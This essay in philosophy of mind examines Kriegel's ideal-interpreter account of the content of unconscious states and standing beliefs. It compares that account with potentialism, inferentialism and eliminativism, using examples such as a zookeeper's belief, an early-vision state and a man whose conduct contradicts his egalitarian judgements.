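# Kriegel's ideal interpreter and the content of states without experience

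## An unconscious state of early vision and the problem it raises

Thoughts, perceptions, sentences and maps are about things. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, and they call what a state or sign represents its *content*. The belief that snow is white, for example, has the content that snow is white. Some mental states also have a felt side. There is something it is like to taste coffee, to be in pain or to see a blue cup, and philosophers call this *phenomenal consciousness*, or simply experience. Until fairly recently, most philosophers of mind treated content and experience separately. They attributed content to beliefs and feeling to pains, and thought that a theory of one did not have to mention the other.

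Uriah Kriegel belongs to a group of philosophers who think that aboutness begins in experience. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, he contrasts their approach with the one that has dominated since the late 1970s. The dominant approach looks for the source of aboutness in a natural relation, usually some kind of *tracking*, by which a state inside the head responds to a condition outside it. Things that track nothing, such as paintings and traffic signs, then get their aboutness from things that do. Kriegel agrees that some things get their aboutness from others, but he thinks the original source is a certain kind of felt character. Everything else that is about anything has *derived content*, which is content that a thing has because of its relation to other things that have content.

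*Phenomenal intentionality* is the intentionality that a state has purely in virtue of its felt character. In the usual example, someone who has a visual experience with the look of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, whether or not anyone interprets the experience or traces its causes. The term dates from two papers that circulated in the late 1990s, one by Brian Loar and one by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. Kriegel thinks the idea is much older, and that Franz Brentano and his students probably recognised no other kind of intentionality.

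The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes two main views about how much intentionality is phenomenal. According to the strong thesis, every intentional state is a phenomenal intentional state. According to the moderate thesis, every intentional state either is one or has its intentionality at least partly in virtue of states that are. Both theses concern only actual intentional states, not all possible ones. Few philosophers hold the strong thesis, though Katalin Farkas, David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of it. Most proponents of phenomenal intentionality, including Kriegel, hold the moderate thesis.

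Both theses have difficulty with *non-phenomenal states*, which have no felt character. The most familiar are *standing beliefs*, which a person holds even when not thinking about them. Someone thinking about lunch, for example, still believes that grass is green. Cognitive scientists describe a second kind, which is harder to deal with because these states seem never to enter experience.

Suppose a woman reaches for a mug, and her hand turns to fit the handle before it gets there. To explain this, vision scientists posit a series of processing stages between the retina and the movement. David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, includes a stage called the 2.5-D sketch, which represents the distance and slant of each visible patch of surface relative to the viewer. Other researchers describe the dorsal stream, a pathway from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe that guides reaching and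 grasping, as representing the shape and orientation of objects. Suppose also that, according to the science, a state at one such stage represents the handle as leaning to the left. The woman has a conscious experience of seeing the mug, but there is nothing it is like for her to be in the state that turns her wrist.

Phillips questions the last point in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, arguing that the standard arguments for unconscious perception rely on contentious background assumptions. But the philosophical problem requires only one state that science describes as representing something and that has no felt character. If vision does not provide an example, the unconscious representations of syntax that linguists posit would. If the visual state is as the science describes it, a defender of the strong thesis must say either that it has no content or that it has a felt character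 that has escaped notice. A defender of the moderate thesis can also say that its content comes from some experience, but must then explain which experience and how.

The main reason to start from experience, despite this trouble, is that experience alone seems able to settle exactly what a state is about. Vitasovic's *Unconscious Content* (2016) illustrates the difficulty for tracking. A state that limes regularly cause may also respond to unripe lemons, and the causal link does not settle whether the state represents limes and sometimes errs, or represents limes-or-unripe-lemons and never does. Facts about what a state does inside the head also seem to leave its content open. But to the person having the thought, its content seems definite, and Horgan and George Graham trace this to the fact that there is something it is like to think that very thought. Their argument needs *cognitive phenomenology*,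 a felt character that belongs to thinking itself and not just to the images and inner speech that go with it. Many philosophers deny that thinking has any such character. The argument also pushes towards dualism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because if all the physical facts together leave content open and experience settles it, experience must be something more than the physical facts.

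One way to keep both the visual state's content and the strong thesis is to give the state a felt character of its own. Pitt and David Bourget have each suggested that people may have some phenomenal states of which they are unaware, and that unconscious processing may include some of these. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, goes further, arguing that the qualities which carry content can exist with no consciousness at all. He borrows Leopold Stubenberg's comparison with a reel of film, whose colours are just as colourful when the projector is off. Coleman complains that most philosophers who reject such qualities, including Kriegel, simply stipulate that qualities must be conscious. The complaint seems fair. Applied to the woman's wrist, however, the proposal requires a substantial extra assumption, since nothing in the science of grasping calls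 for unfelt qualities beyond what the neurons do. And if qualities can fix content without consciousness, it is less clear why anyone should think of *experience* as the source of content.

Kriegel looks for an account on which the visual state has derived content. In the fourth chapter of *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), according to Orlando's review (2012), he considers and rejects potentialism, inferentialism and eliminativism before defending his own theory, interpretivism. Interpretivism, roughly as Maher's review of the book puts it, is the view that a state without experience has a content if it would tend to induce an ideal interpreter to think that it has that content. Kriegel wants one account to cover both standing beliefs and unconscious processing. The visual state is therefore a good test of the other three theories, since each gives a sensible account of standing beliefs.

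### Potentialism

John Searle developed the best-known rival view in the early 1990s. He held that an unconscious state has content because it could become conscious, and that being in such a state means being disposed to produce a conscious state with that content.

Searle's argument relies on what he calls aspectual shape. People always think about a thing under some aspect. For example, a person can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is, even though both are Venus. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Unconscious states genuinely have intentionality, and all genuine intentionality involves an aspect, so an unconscious belief about the evening star has an aspect too. But according to Searle, an unconscious belief is only brain activity, and there are no aspects at the level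 of neurons. The belief must therefore get its aspect from somewhere else, and the only possible source is the fact that it would present Venus as the evening star if it were conscious. If that is a fact, the belief could be conscious.

Kriegel reads "could be conscious" narrowly. A state is potentially conscious if it is conscious in some possible world with the same laws of psychology as the actual one, so that it just happens to be unconscious. Without this restriction, even an amoeba could be conscious, since there is arguably some possible world in which it is, and everything would count as potentially conscious. The belief about Venus passes Kriegel's test, but the state that turns the woman's wrist appears to fail it. She cannot bring it to mind by attending harder or reflecting longer, and the obstacle looks like a standing feature of human psychology.

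Searle accepts that most of the unconscious states in cognitive science have no intentionality, because they are not even potentially conscious, and he presents this as a conflict with the science. Potentialism therefore implies that the visual state has no content.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1994 that no reading of "potentially conscious" makes Searle's claims both plausible and damaging to cognitive science. On the loose reading, for example, the visual state could be conscious, as the amoeba could, and Searle does not disagree with the scientists. On the strict reading, the state could not be conscious, but then a scientist may ask why a condition that suits beliefs about Venus should apply to theories of grasping. Martin Davies (1995) was more conciliatory, arguing that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality but that cognitive science also uses other kinds,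 which do not depend on consciousness.

Searle's best answer to Davies is to ask what fixes the aspect in these other kinds. If they are only tracking, they can't distinguish the handle's leaning to the left from any other property that always goes with it, and Searle can fairly doubt that so coarse a relation amounts to aboutness. Kriegel's 2003 paper gives a reply on behalf of naturalists in general, though he had some sympathy with Searle's conclusion. The reply is that Searle never explains what gives a *conscious* thought its aspect. If it is some subtle natural relation between neurons and the world, unconscious neurons might stand in the same relation, and Searle can no longer assume that they have no aspects of their own. If it is nothing natural, Searle has given up naturalism, and a naturalist will take that as a reason to reject his argument.

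Potentialism also faces a worry about the cases it was made for. Pitt and Coleman have both objected to Searle that a disposition need not share the properties of what it brings about. Vitasovic adds her own example of a lopsided stone that makes circular waves when thrown into a pond, without itself being circular. It is therefore unclear why a brain state that causes a thought about the evening star should itself be about the evening star. A potentialist can answer that the comparison is slightly unfair. Glass can be fragile without being broken, but what makes it fragile is that it would break. In the same way, the thought that a belief would produce may be what makes it *that* belief. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means accepting that the belief has its content in a different sense from the thought, which Strawson and others would regard as conceding everything.

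Two further objections concern the link between believing and thinking. Christopher Peacocke (1998) held that a tendency to think that *p* is not enough for a belief that *p* without the right behaviour. A man may sincerely think egalitarian thoughts whenever the subject comes up and still treat women badly, and it is natural to credit him with a sexist belief that contradicts his conscious thoughts. Henry Schiller (2020) described the reverse case, in which a person believes something but has no disposition to judge it true. A potentialist could meet the first case by requiring the right behaviour as well as the disposition. But the visual state also contributes to behaviour, and once behaviour helps to settle content, requiring potential consciousness begins to look arbitrary.

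### Inferentialism

The inferentialist holds that an unconscious state gets its content from conscious states of the same mind, without having to become conscious itself. Loar held that much of the content of thought comes from "lateral connections" between thoughts and other mental states, in a network that ultimately gets its content from experience. Vitasovic reports that Horgan and Graham considered three positions on the unconscious. They rejected the first, that unconscious states have no determinate content, as incompatible with realism about the unconscious. The second was in effect Searle's. They preferred the third, on which the conscious states in a cognitive system serve as "anchor points", and the other states acquire determinate content through their place in a rationally coherent system. Vitasovic notes that they neither develop the proposal nor argue for it.

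For example, a man might consciously believe that if the shop is shut he must borrow some milk. A moment later he consciously believes that he must borrow some milk, without ever consciously thinking that the shop is shut. Something unconscious led him from the first belief to the second. If this was a belief that the shop is shut, he reasoned in the ordinary way, combining an unconscious belief that *p* with a conscious belief that if *p* then *q* to reach a conscious belief that *q*. On this view, the two conscious beliefs already have their contents, and they give the unconscious belief its content.

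They do not quite determine the belief's content. An unconscious belief that the shop is shut and that it is Sunday would have supported the same conclusion, and so would a belief that every shop in town is shut. One inference leaves many candidates, so the inferentialist has to use the rest of the man's reasoning to rule some out. If he would be surprised to learn that it was Sunday, that rules out the first candidate. If a belief is used in a lot of reasoning, this method may leave very few candidates.

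The visual state turns the woman's wrist but takes part in no such reasoning. States like it may also help cause her experience of the mug, but causing an experience is different from supplying a premise for it. Psychologists say that the visual system infers the slant of a surface from shading and other cues. In *The Rational Role of Experience*, Bourget (2017) accepts that such talk is useful but reserves "thinking" and "reasoning" for processes that operate on contents present in consciousness. He regards his disagreement with people who use the words more broadly as verbal. If inferentialism requires inferences in his sense, the visual state has no link to an anchor and therefore no content.

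The inferentialist can relax the requirement and let any suitable functional connection to experience give a state content. Bourget describes a view of this type, which he calls *phenomenal functionalism*, on which an experience of red represents red directly, while the abstract concept of a colour gets its content from its functional connections to colour experiences. The relaxed view can account for the content of the visual state, but it seems to assign content too widely. The curvature of the woman's lens and the flow of blood to her retina also affect her experience in regular ways, and nobody thinks that they represent mugs.

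To keep these out, an inferentialist should appeal to the rational coherence that Horgan and Graham ask for. If the stages of visual processing have the contents that the science gives them, the passage from one to the next makes sense, as when a certain pattern of shading, together with light from above, leads to a certain slant. No comparable assignment makes sense of blood flow. This is a good reply, and probably the best one available, but it gives the woman's experiences very little role in fixing the content. The content is instead fixed by the fact that one assignment makes better sense of the pattern than another, which is close to what Kriegel has an ideal interpreter judge. Perhaps this is why Bourget lists Kriegel among the philosophers who hold phenomenal functionalism or something near it.

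An earlier argument of Bourget's, from 2010, helps the inferentialist on one point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the low-level systems that supposedly support unconscious representations do not seem intentional outside the organisms they belong to. If the relevant piece of the woman's brain were alive in a dish, and electrodes fed it the pulses her eyes used to supply, it would go into the same state as before. Yet most people would hesitate to say that something in the dish was about the lean of a handle. If they are right, whatever content the state had in the woman came entirely from its place in her.

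The intuition is strong enough, but the imagined operation changes several things at once. It cuts the tissue off from her experiences, but also from mugs, from her hand and from whatever role the tissue had in guiding her hand to a mug. A defender of tracking theories will say that these other losses explain the intuition, just as a pressure gauge no longer measures anything once it is unscrewed from the boiler. A cleaner test would remove only the experience and leave the tissue in a body that reaches and grips exactly as hers does. Intuitions about that case are much less steady. So Bourget's argument gives some reason to think that the visual state's content is derived, but much less reason to think that it derives from experience.

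### Eliminativism

Perhaps the visual state has no content. Eliminativists say this about some or all states without experience. Galen Strawson (2008) says it about standing beliefs: "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." On his view, it is to be disposed to be in one. Mendelovici (2018) denies that standing beliefs and unconscious processing have genuine intentionality. Pitt agrees with them about standing beliefs, but he also suggests that we are unaware of some phenomenal states, which would allow certain visual states to have content.

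An eliminativist accepts that the visual state exists, that the neurons' firing varies with the lean of the handle, and that the wrist turns as a result. But she denies that any of this is *about* the handle.

The natural objection is that the explanation seems to need the content. On this view, the woman's wrist turned to the left because her visual system represented the handle as leaning to the left. Searle himself argued in this way that unconscious beliefs have intentionality, since they explain what people do and only states with genuine intentionality could do so.

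Kriegel gave eliminativists the materials for an answer in 2003. When a fish detects a whale and flees, some state of its brain carries information about the whale and causes the flight. Yet there may be no fact as to whether the information concerns a whale or, say, a set of whale parts joined together. If there is no such fact, and genuine intentionality always comes with a definite aspect, the fish's state lacks genuine intentionality. The flight can still be explained, perhaps simply by the fact that the brain state carries the information it does, much as tracks in the snow carry information about a thief. An eliminativist can say the same about the wrist.

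The answer explains success better than failure. If an odd shadow makes the woman turn her wrist too far, a vision scientist would say that the state misrepresented the handle. But if the state carries information only by varying with its causes, and both leaning handles and odd shadows cause it, then it indicates only that one or the other is present, and it can't be wrong about that. The same problem arose with the lime and the unripe lemon. The eliminativist's best reply is to explain the error by function. A state that normally helps the hand fit the handle has failed to do so this time, just as a valve can fail to close without having a false belief. Whether function can explain error without becoming a theory of content itself is a large question, and many naturalists think it can't.

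By 2011 Kriegel had rejected eliminativism along with the other two. Philosophers dispute how much he and the eliminativists disagree about. Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) and Mendelovici have stressed how much common ground there is with cognitive science. Everyone accepts that unconscious states play functional roles, track conditions in the world, have no felt character, and can fruitfully be treated as if they represented things. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the parallel dispute over standing beliefs may be partly terminological. Mendelovici even accepts a notion of derived representation that captures many of the contents people ordinarily ascribe, and denies only that it is genuine intentionality.

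That narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. If it is fruitful to treat the visual state as representing a handle leaning left, but not as representing the price of milk or a handle leaning right, then some ascriptions are better than others, and something must make them so. An eliminativist can answer that the better ascriptions are useful summaries of the usual facts about tracking and function. Kriegel holds that an ascription can do more than summarise these facts if the right sort of interpreter would make it.

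## A belief nobody is thinking about: how the account works

A zookeeper filling in her tax return is not thinking about monkeys, but she still believes, as she has for years, that monkeys like bananas. According to interpretivism, her belief has the content that monkeys like bananas because an ideal interpreter who knew the relevant facts about her would ascribe that content to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the account as a biconditional, a claim of the form "this if and only if that". In slightly simplified words:

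A non-phenomenal state *s* has the derived content *C* if and only if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe *C* to *s*.

Here *s* is the zookeeper's belief and *C* is the content that monkeys like bananas. The belief has this content if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe it to the belief. It has the content that monkeys like mangoes only if the interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content.

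A philosopher could accept the biconditional without being an interpretivist. An ideal interpreter would conclude that Napoleon lost at Waterloo if and only if he did lose, but the interpreter's conclusion is not why he lost. Someone who thinks that tracking fixes the content of the zookeeper's belief can say the same about that content. An interpreter who knows what tracks what, and makes no mistakes, will ascribe the right content, so the biconditional is true. But the interpreter only discovers content the belief already has. As Orlando reads Kriegel's 2011 book, Kriegel goes further and claims that non-phenomenal states have their contents *in virtue of* an ideal interpreter's ascribing them. On this view, the zookeeper's belief is about monkeys because the interpreter would take it to be.

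### What the interpreter knows

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ideal interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world, phenomenal or not, except the facts about derived content. The phenomenal facts include what the zookeeper's experiences are like. They also include what some of those experiences are about, because some experiences are about things purely in virtue of how they feel. So the interpreter knows that she once watched a monkey climb down from a roof for a banana, that she was pleased when it did, and that she is now thinking about her mileage allowance. The non-phenomenal facts range from the firing of her neurons to the layout of the zoo. Presumably they also include what she would do in situations that never arise, such as having to choose between a banana and a lemon to lure a monkey out of a tree.

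The interpreter does not know at the start that any of the zookeeper's states is a belief about monkeys. If it did, it would ascribe that content because the belief already had it, and the account would not explain why the belief has it. Kriegel treats the meanings of words as derived too, so the interpreter cannot simply read her emails. It knows which marks she typed and what she was consciously thinking as she typed them, but it has to work out what the marks mean. It also cannot consult her colleagues' standing beliefs about her, because it has yet to work out the contents of those beliefs.

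The interpreter has to infer that she believes monkeys like bananas, because no inventory of neurons, bananas and feelings lists that belief. Being perfectly rational, it considers every hypothesis and weighs the evidence without error. It notices that she packs bananas when she wants the monkeys to come indoors, and that she would be puzzled if they ignored the fruit. The hypothesis that she believes monkeys like anything yellow would explain the bananas, but it wrongly implies that she would be just as happy to pack lemons. The hypothesis that she believes monkeys hate bananas and wants to upset them also fits the packing, and might fit most of what she does around monkeys, but it does not fit her pleasure when they eat. The ideal interpreter already knows about that pleasure, whereas an observer might have to guess at it from her face.

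A perfectly rational interpreter need not conclude that the person it interprets is perfectly rational too. If the zookeeper buys lottery tickets only on her birthday because she thinks she is luckier then, the interpreter can recognise this as a superstition. How rational it should presume her to be is a separate question, which Kriegel settles with a principle from Donald Davidson.

The biconditional requires only that the interpreter be *disposed* to ascribe the content, because nobody else will ever think about most of the zookeeper's beliefs. If those beliefs needed an actual ascription, she would lose her belief about bananas whenever people stopped thinking about her, and a colleague's bad guess might give her a belief she does not have. Many philosophers have treated colour in a similar way. On their view, a tomato in a dark cellar is red because it would look red to a normal viewer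 in good light, even if nobody ever sees it.

### Differences between Kriegel's formulations

Kriegel published two versions of the account in 2011 and a third in his 2013 overview of the phenomenal intentionality programme. All three give the same result for the zookeeper, but they differ in ways that matter for other cases.

The book's definition depends on what a state would tend to induce an ideal interpreter to think. Maher also gives a rougher version, in which a thing without experience has intentionality if people can fruitfully predict and explain it by treating it as having intentionality. The difference matters because how fruitful a prediction is depends on who makes it. A colleague who knows little about the zookeeper may get good predictions from a crude hypothesis about her, while a neuroscientist may have no use for beliefs at all. An ideal interpreter removes this dependence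 on the predictor's interests and limitations. Maher adds that the book leaves intentionality with two sources, conscious experience and the ability to interpret things fruitfully, but that experience is the ultimate one, since without it nobody could interpret anything.

*Cognitive Phenomenology as the Basis of Unconscious Content* gives the most explicit version of the account. An unconscious item has a certain content just when there could be an ideal interpreter, a set of conditions and a conscious state such that, under those conditions, the item would produce that state in the interpreter, and the state would represent the item as having that content. Kriegel takes this to hold with epistemic necessity, which means roughly that it holds however the actual world turns out to be. He describes the ideal interpreter in terms of skill, as one who would apply Daniel Dennett's method of interpretation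 perfectly in all conditions. This probably differs little from the encyclopedia's description, because nobody could apply the method perfectly while missing relevant facts, but a description in terms of knowledge makes clear what the interpreter must not know in advance.

Like the book, the paper locates the disposition in the belief rather than in the interpreter. The belief must be disposed to elicit the right interpretation, whether or not it ever does. We could instead attribute the disposition to the interpreter, just as we can say either that sugar is disposed to dissolve in water or that water is disposed to dissolve sugar, and the choice seems to matter little. But the zookeeper is the one who has the belief, and it is easier to see how its content could belong to her if the disposition is a feature of her own state.

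More significantly, the paper requires only *a* possible ideal interpreter. If two such interpreters could respond differently to the same belief, the belief would have both contents. The encyclopedia's wording leaves open what would follow from such a disagreement.

In Kriegel's overview, an unconscious belief has its content because "the best (conscious) interpretation of the system" would attribute to the system a belief with that content. Kriegel does not mention a disposition or an ideal interpreter there, though the best interpretation may simply be the one an ideal interpreter would give. The emphasis on the whole system is still useful, because an interpreter cannot work out the zookeeper's beliefs one by one. Packing bananas indicates that she thinks monkeys like them only if she also wants to please or attract the monkeys. The evidence for that desire is largely her other actions,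 which support conclusions about her desires only given further assumptions about her beliefs. The interpreter therefore has to find a set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of all her conduct together.

The overview's version also attributes the belief to the zookeeper rather than to some part of her brain. This suits standing beliefs, since there may be no single piece of her brain that is her belief about bananas. It suits the state of early vision less well, because scientists have picked out a particular stage of processing and want to know what a state at that stage represents. Kriegel can cover both cases if the interpreter first finds the best interpretation of the whole system and then uses it to assign contents to any particular states there are.

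### What comes from Davidson and Dennett

Davidson's radical interpreter has to understand a speaker without a dictionary and without already knowing what the speaker believes. Suppose a man shouts the same word every time a snake appears. He may mean *snake* and believe that there is a snake, or he may mean *stick* and believe, wrongly every time, that there is a stick. The interpreter can't tell which from the shouting alone, because what the man says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which says that the interpreter should assume the speaker is mostly right and consistent. On this assumption, the word means *snake*. Davidson thought charity was more than a good working guess, because a creature would have no beliefs if no interpretation could make its beliefs mostly true and coherent.

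Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can predict a good chess program's moves by working out the best move, without knowing anything about its code. According to Dennett, to be a believer is just to be something whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

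Orlando names Davidson and Dennett as the inspiration for Kriegel's account. Kriegel's interpreter uses Dennett's method and applies Davidson's principle of charity. The main change is that interpretation fixes only non-phenomenal content. Davidson and Dennett meant their accounts to cover both conscious and unconscious thoughts, and Kriegel notes that for Dennett all intentionality is derived, so contents derive from one another and never from anything underived. For Kriegel, the zookeeper's conscious thought about her mileage allowance has its content whatever an interpreter would make of it. His interpreter begins with part of the speaker's mind already understood, whereas Davidson's begins with her noises and surroundings.

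This narrows the role of charity. Orlando explains that in Kriegel's book every kind of ascription requires charity except ascribing conscious states to oneself. The zookeeper can know that she is thinking about mileage without assuming that she is rational. But anyone who wants to know what she believes about monkeys, perhaps including the zookeeper herself, has to assume something of the kind. Kriegel also disagrees with Dennett about truth. Critics have often taken Dennett to mean that beliefs are useful fictions, a reading he resisted. Kriegel cannot be read this way, since he holds that the interpreter's ascriptions are literally true.

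*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (2022) sorts theories of intentionality by grammatical person. Theories that begin from the subject's own experience are first-personal, theories of interpretation are perhaps second-personal, and theories that appeal to causes and information are third-personal. Kriegel's account is first-personal about the zookeeper's conscious thoughts and second-personal about her standing beliefs. It may also have a third-personal element, because in the 2011 book he wonders what the interpreter is responding to.

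An ideal interpreter would respond differently to the zookeeper's belief and to her pulse, and something must explain the difference. Dennett spoke of "real patterns" in behaviour that an interpreter can find. Kriegel takes these to be features that a thing has independently of interpretation, and he suggests that they may be patterns of tracking. If a state of the zookeeper tracks the eating habits of monkeys, the interpreter detects this and so takes the state to be about those habits.

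Orlando objects that Kriegel must choose whether causal relations or interpretation guided by charity fixes the content. She sees no point in bringing in the interpreter's perspective if the interpreter has to follow the causal relations. She is also puzzled that the interpreter's evidence changes with Kriegel's theory of conscious experience. When he combines interpretivism with a tracking theory of experience, the interpreter looks for causal relations to the environment. When he combines it with adverbialism, which treats being directed at something as a non-relational feature of an experience, the interpreter looks for that kind of directedness instead.

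Her objection would be decisive if causal relations settled content on their own, but Kriegel and most of his allies deny that they do, since tracking leaves several candidates open, as it did with the limes. The causal facts could then narrow the candidates, and the interpreter could use charity to choose among those that remain. But it is hard to explain what a perfectly rational interpreter would base this choice on. If it chooses for a reason, the reason seems to be some further fact about the zookeeper, and one can ask why that fact does not fix the content by itself. An interpretivist has to answer that charity is a standard of interpretation, not a further fact about the zookeeper, and that without an interpreter nothing would make one assignment of contents the right one.

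### Why the ascription must be a conscious thought

To ascribe a content to the zookeeper's belief, the interpreter has to think that the belief has that content. This thought is about her belief, so it has a content too. If the thought's content were also derived, the thought would need its own interpreter, and so on without end. Kriegel allows that a particular act of interpretation may be unconscious, but any series of such acts must end in a conscious one whose content is not derived.

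It is not obvious what felt character such a thought could have. We can easily think of an experience of a red cube as presenting a red cube, but the interpreter has to think that a certain state of a certain woman represents monkeys as liking bananas. A mental picture of a monkey eating a banana is not specific enough, because the same picture could accompany the thought that monkeys steal bananas, or a thought about one particular monkey and not about anyone's beliefs. Inner speech seems more promising, since the sentence "she believes that monkeys like bananas" is specific enough, but words have derived content, and hearing them silently does not supply their meaning. If neither images nor inner words can provide the content, it must come from a felt character that belongs to thinking itself. This is the cognitive phenomenology of Kriegel's title, and he concludes that all unconscious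 content ultimately rests on the variety found in acts of interpretation.

Starting from experience does not in general commit anyone to cognitive phenomenology, the view that thought has a felt character beyond the sensory. Kriegel complains that some commentators treat phenomenal intentionality as if it were tied to cognitive phenomenology by definition. He says that a philosopher could hold that all felt character is sensory and still accept every main thesis of the programme. Alex Byrne, reviewing the collection in which Kriegel's overview appeared, also insists on keeping the two notions apart. Interpretivism, however, needs a strong form of cognitive phenomenology. On one weaker view that Kriegel describes, believing feels different from hoping or supposing, but one belief does not feel different from another. That view is too weak for interpretivism, because ascribing a belief about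 bananas must feel different from ascribing a belief about mangoes, or the felt character could not settle which content the interpreter has ascribed.

In *Cognitive phenomenology and conscious thought*, Montague (2015) argues that anyone who believes in conscious thought must accept cognitive phenomenology. She says that a thought is conscious only if its content is, and that sensory experience cannot make the content conscious. A sceptic about cognitive phenomenology can reply that a thought is conscious in a legitimate sense if the thinker can report it and reason from it. This may show that conscious thought does not require cognitive phenomenology, but it would not give Kriegel what he needs, because a thought conscious only in this sense would not get its content from how it feels.

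Other arguments compare two experiences that seem to differ only in what the person is thinking. Galen Strawson imagines a French speaker and someone who doesn't know French listening to the same news broadcast. They hear the same sounds but have different experiences, and Strawson attributes the difference to an experience of understanding. Sceptics attribute it to imagery and emotion, since the French speaker probably pictures some of the events and cares about them.

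The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison by Mendelovici that tries to hold words and visual experience constant. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. In the example, one person mistakenly calls chiliagons "megagons" and is looking at a chiliagon, while another uses the word correctly and is looking at a megagon. Each thinks the words "that is a megagon" while seeing something like a circle. If their experiences still differ, the difference plausibly comes from what they are thinking. The example does not show that their experiences do differ, and Mendelovici's later view is that the felt character of thought is too thin to supply all the contents people ordinarily ascribe to thought.

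Robert Wilson (2003) reported contrary evidence from an experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was President and noticed images and sounds from a televised speech. He then wandered around the room, had the same thought again, and noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theorist can allow thoughts with the same content to differ in felt character. This accommodates the difference between Wilson's two thoughts, but it does not help if the second had no felt character that could fix its content. Introspection is unlikely to settle whether it did, because each side tends to report what its theory predicts.

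These disputes threaten interpretivism less than they seem to. The zookeeper can believe that monkeys like bananas without having any cognitive phenomenology. Kriegel's formula requires it only of a possible interpreter, who could have a much richer conscious life than any human being. If Wilson were right about human thought, this would not refute Kriegel, but it would remove most of the evidence that a thought can get its content from its felt character. It would then be hard to say why an ideal interpreter could have such thoughts.

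Adam Pautz's view keeps the idea of best interpretation without this commitment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a person's sensory experiences and their internal causal roles fix what it is rational for her to believe, which in turn fixes the contents of her beliefs, at least so far as those contents do not depend on her surroundings. The zookeeper believes that monkeys like bananas because this is the rational response to what she has seen and felt. No one has to think anything about her, so the question of what an interpreter's thought feels like does not arise. Pautz also locates the source of the content in her own experience, where many people would expect to find it. But he has to assume that there are facts about what her experiences make it rational to believe, and that these facts are detailed enough to distinguish bananas from everything that resembles them.

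### A man whose conscious thoughts and conduct disagree

The zookeeper's conscious thoughts about monkeys, when she has any, match her behavior. But the man in Peacocke's objection to potentialism sincerely thinks egalitarian thoughts and still treats women badly. To give the interpreter a specific case, suppose he hires engineers and consciously judges women to be as good at engineering as men.

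The interpreter knows the content of this judgement and that it is sincere, because the man has no accompanying thought that he is putting on a show. It also knows that he gives a woman's application a lower mark than a man's when the two differ only in the name. He asks men to check women's calculations and never the reverse. He feels a slight, brief surprise when a woman finds the fault in a design, but not when a man does, and he forgets the surprise at once.

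The hypothesis that he believes women to be worse engineers, even though he consciously judges otherwise, explains the low marks, the checking of sound calculations and the surprise. The marks are too regular to be accidents by someone who believes women to be equally good. Someone who could observe only his behaviour might suspect that he believes women to be worse and is lying about it, but the ideal interpreter knows what he consciously thinks and can rule this out. He might also believe that women are equally good but want the jobs to go to men. That would explain the marks but not the surprise, and it would give him no reason to have sound calculations checked.

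The interpreter would probably accept this last hypothesis and ascribe to him a standing belief that women are worse at engineering, even though this makes him inconsistent. Charity requires making sense of the whole person, and the other hypotheses make him consistent only by leaving much of his conduct senseless. If so, he has that belief on Kriegel's account.

He may still have the egalitarian belief. His conscious judgement has its content in any case, but a judgement is a passing event, and the interpreter still has to decide whether a standing belief lies behind it. If he argues for equal pay at meetings and objects to his brother's jokes when he has nothing to gain, something lasting has to explain this behaviour too, and the best interpretation may include both beliefs. If the judgement never affects what he does, the interpreter has much less reason to ascribe an egalitarian belief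 to him.

An account that relies on the man's own conscious judgements easily explains his egalitarian belief but has trouble with his sexist one. If a standing belief takes its content from the judgement it disposes him to make, and he is disposed to judge that women are equally good, then there is no sexist judgement to give a sexist belief its content. A defender can reply that the man *would* make the sexist judgement in the right circumstances, perhaps after years of therapy. But a forceful therapist might also persuade a man without any sexist beliefs that he had been sexist all along. To distinguish therapy that uncovers a belief from therapy that creates one, the defender has to look at how the man marked applications before therapy began, which is the evidence Kriegel's interpreter was using.

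The case is less helpful against someone who denies that the man has a sexist belief at all and says he may have only sexist habits, which need no content. How plausible this is depends on how far his sexist conduct extends beyond familiar situations. If he would also bet his own money against a team led by a woman, and would advise a friend not to take a job under her, he seems to be drawing conclusions from a belief. A habit of giving low marks to applications would not lead him to make the bet. Real people are often less consistent, treating women as equals in one setting but not in another. An ideal interpreter might not be disposed to ascribe any simple belief about women's abilities to a man like that, and the account then implies, correctly it seems, that he does not have one.

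### One rule where other theories need two

The same rule covers the zookeeper, the man who hires engineers, and the state of early vision. Kriegel's overview extends it to things outside the mind. A sentence or a picture has its content because the best conscious interpretation would assign that content to it.

A potentialist cannot say this, because ink on a page is not even potentially conscious. Kriegel suggests that potentialists add a second rule, such as Paul Grice's proposal that words get their meanings from what speakers intend to communicate. Inferentialism needs a supplement too, since a picture on a wall has no inferential connections to anybody's conscious states.

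How much Kriegel gains by using one rule for both cases depends on whether the cases are alike. The zookeeper's belief helps to explain what she packs, whereas a sentence in a closed book does nothing, so a philosopher may think they should have separate rules. Grice's proposal may not even be an extra commitment, because any account of communication is likely to involve speakers' intentions. Kriegel's own rule also applies only to derived content, so he, like every theorist in this family, needs a separate theory of what makes conscious experiences about things. If theories were judged by how few rules they need, eliminativism would be the best, since it has no derived content to explain.

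## The interpreter's own thoughts: is the account circular?

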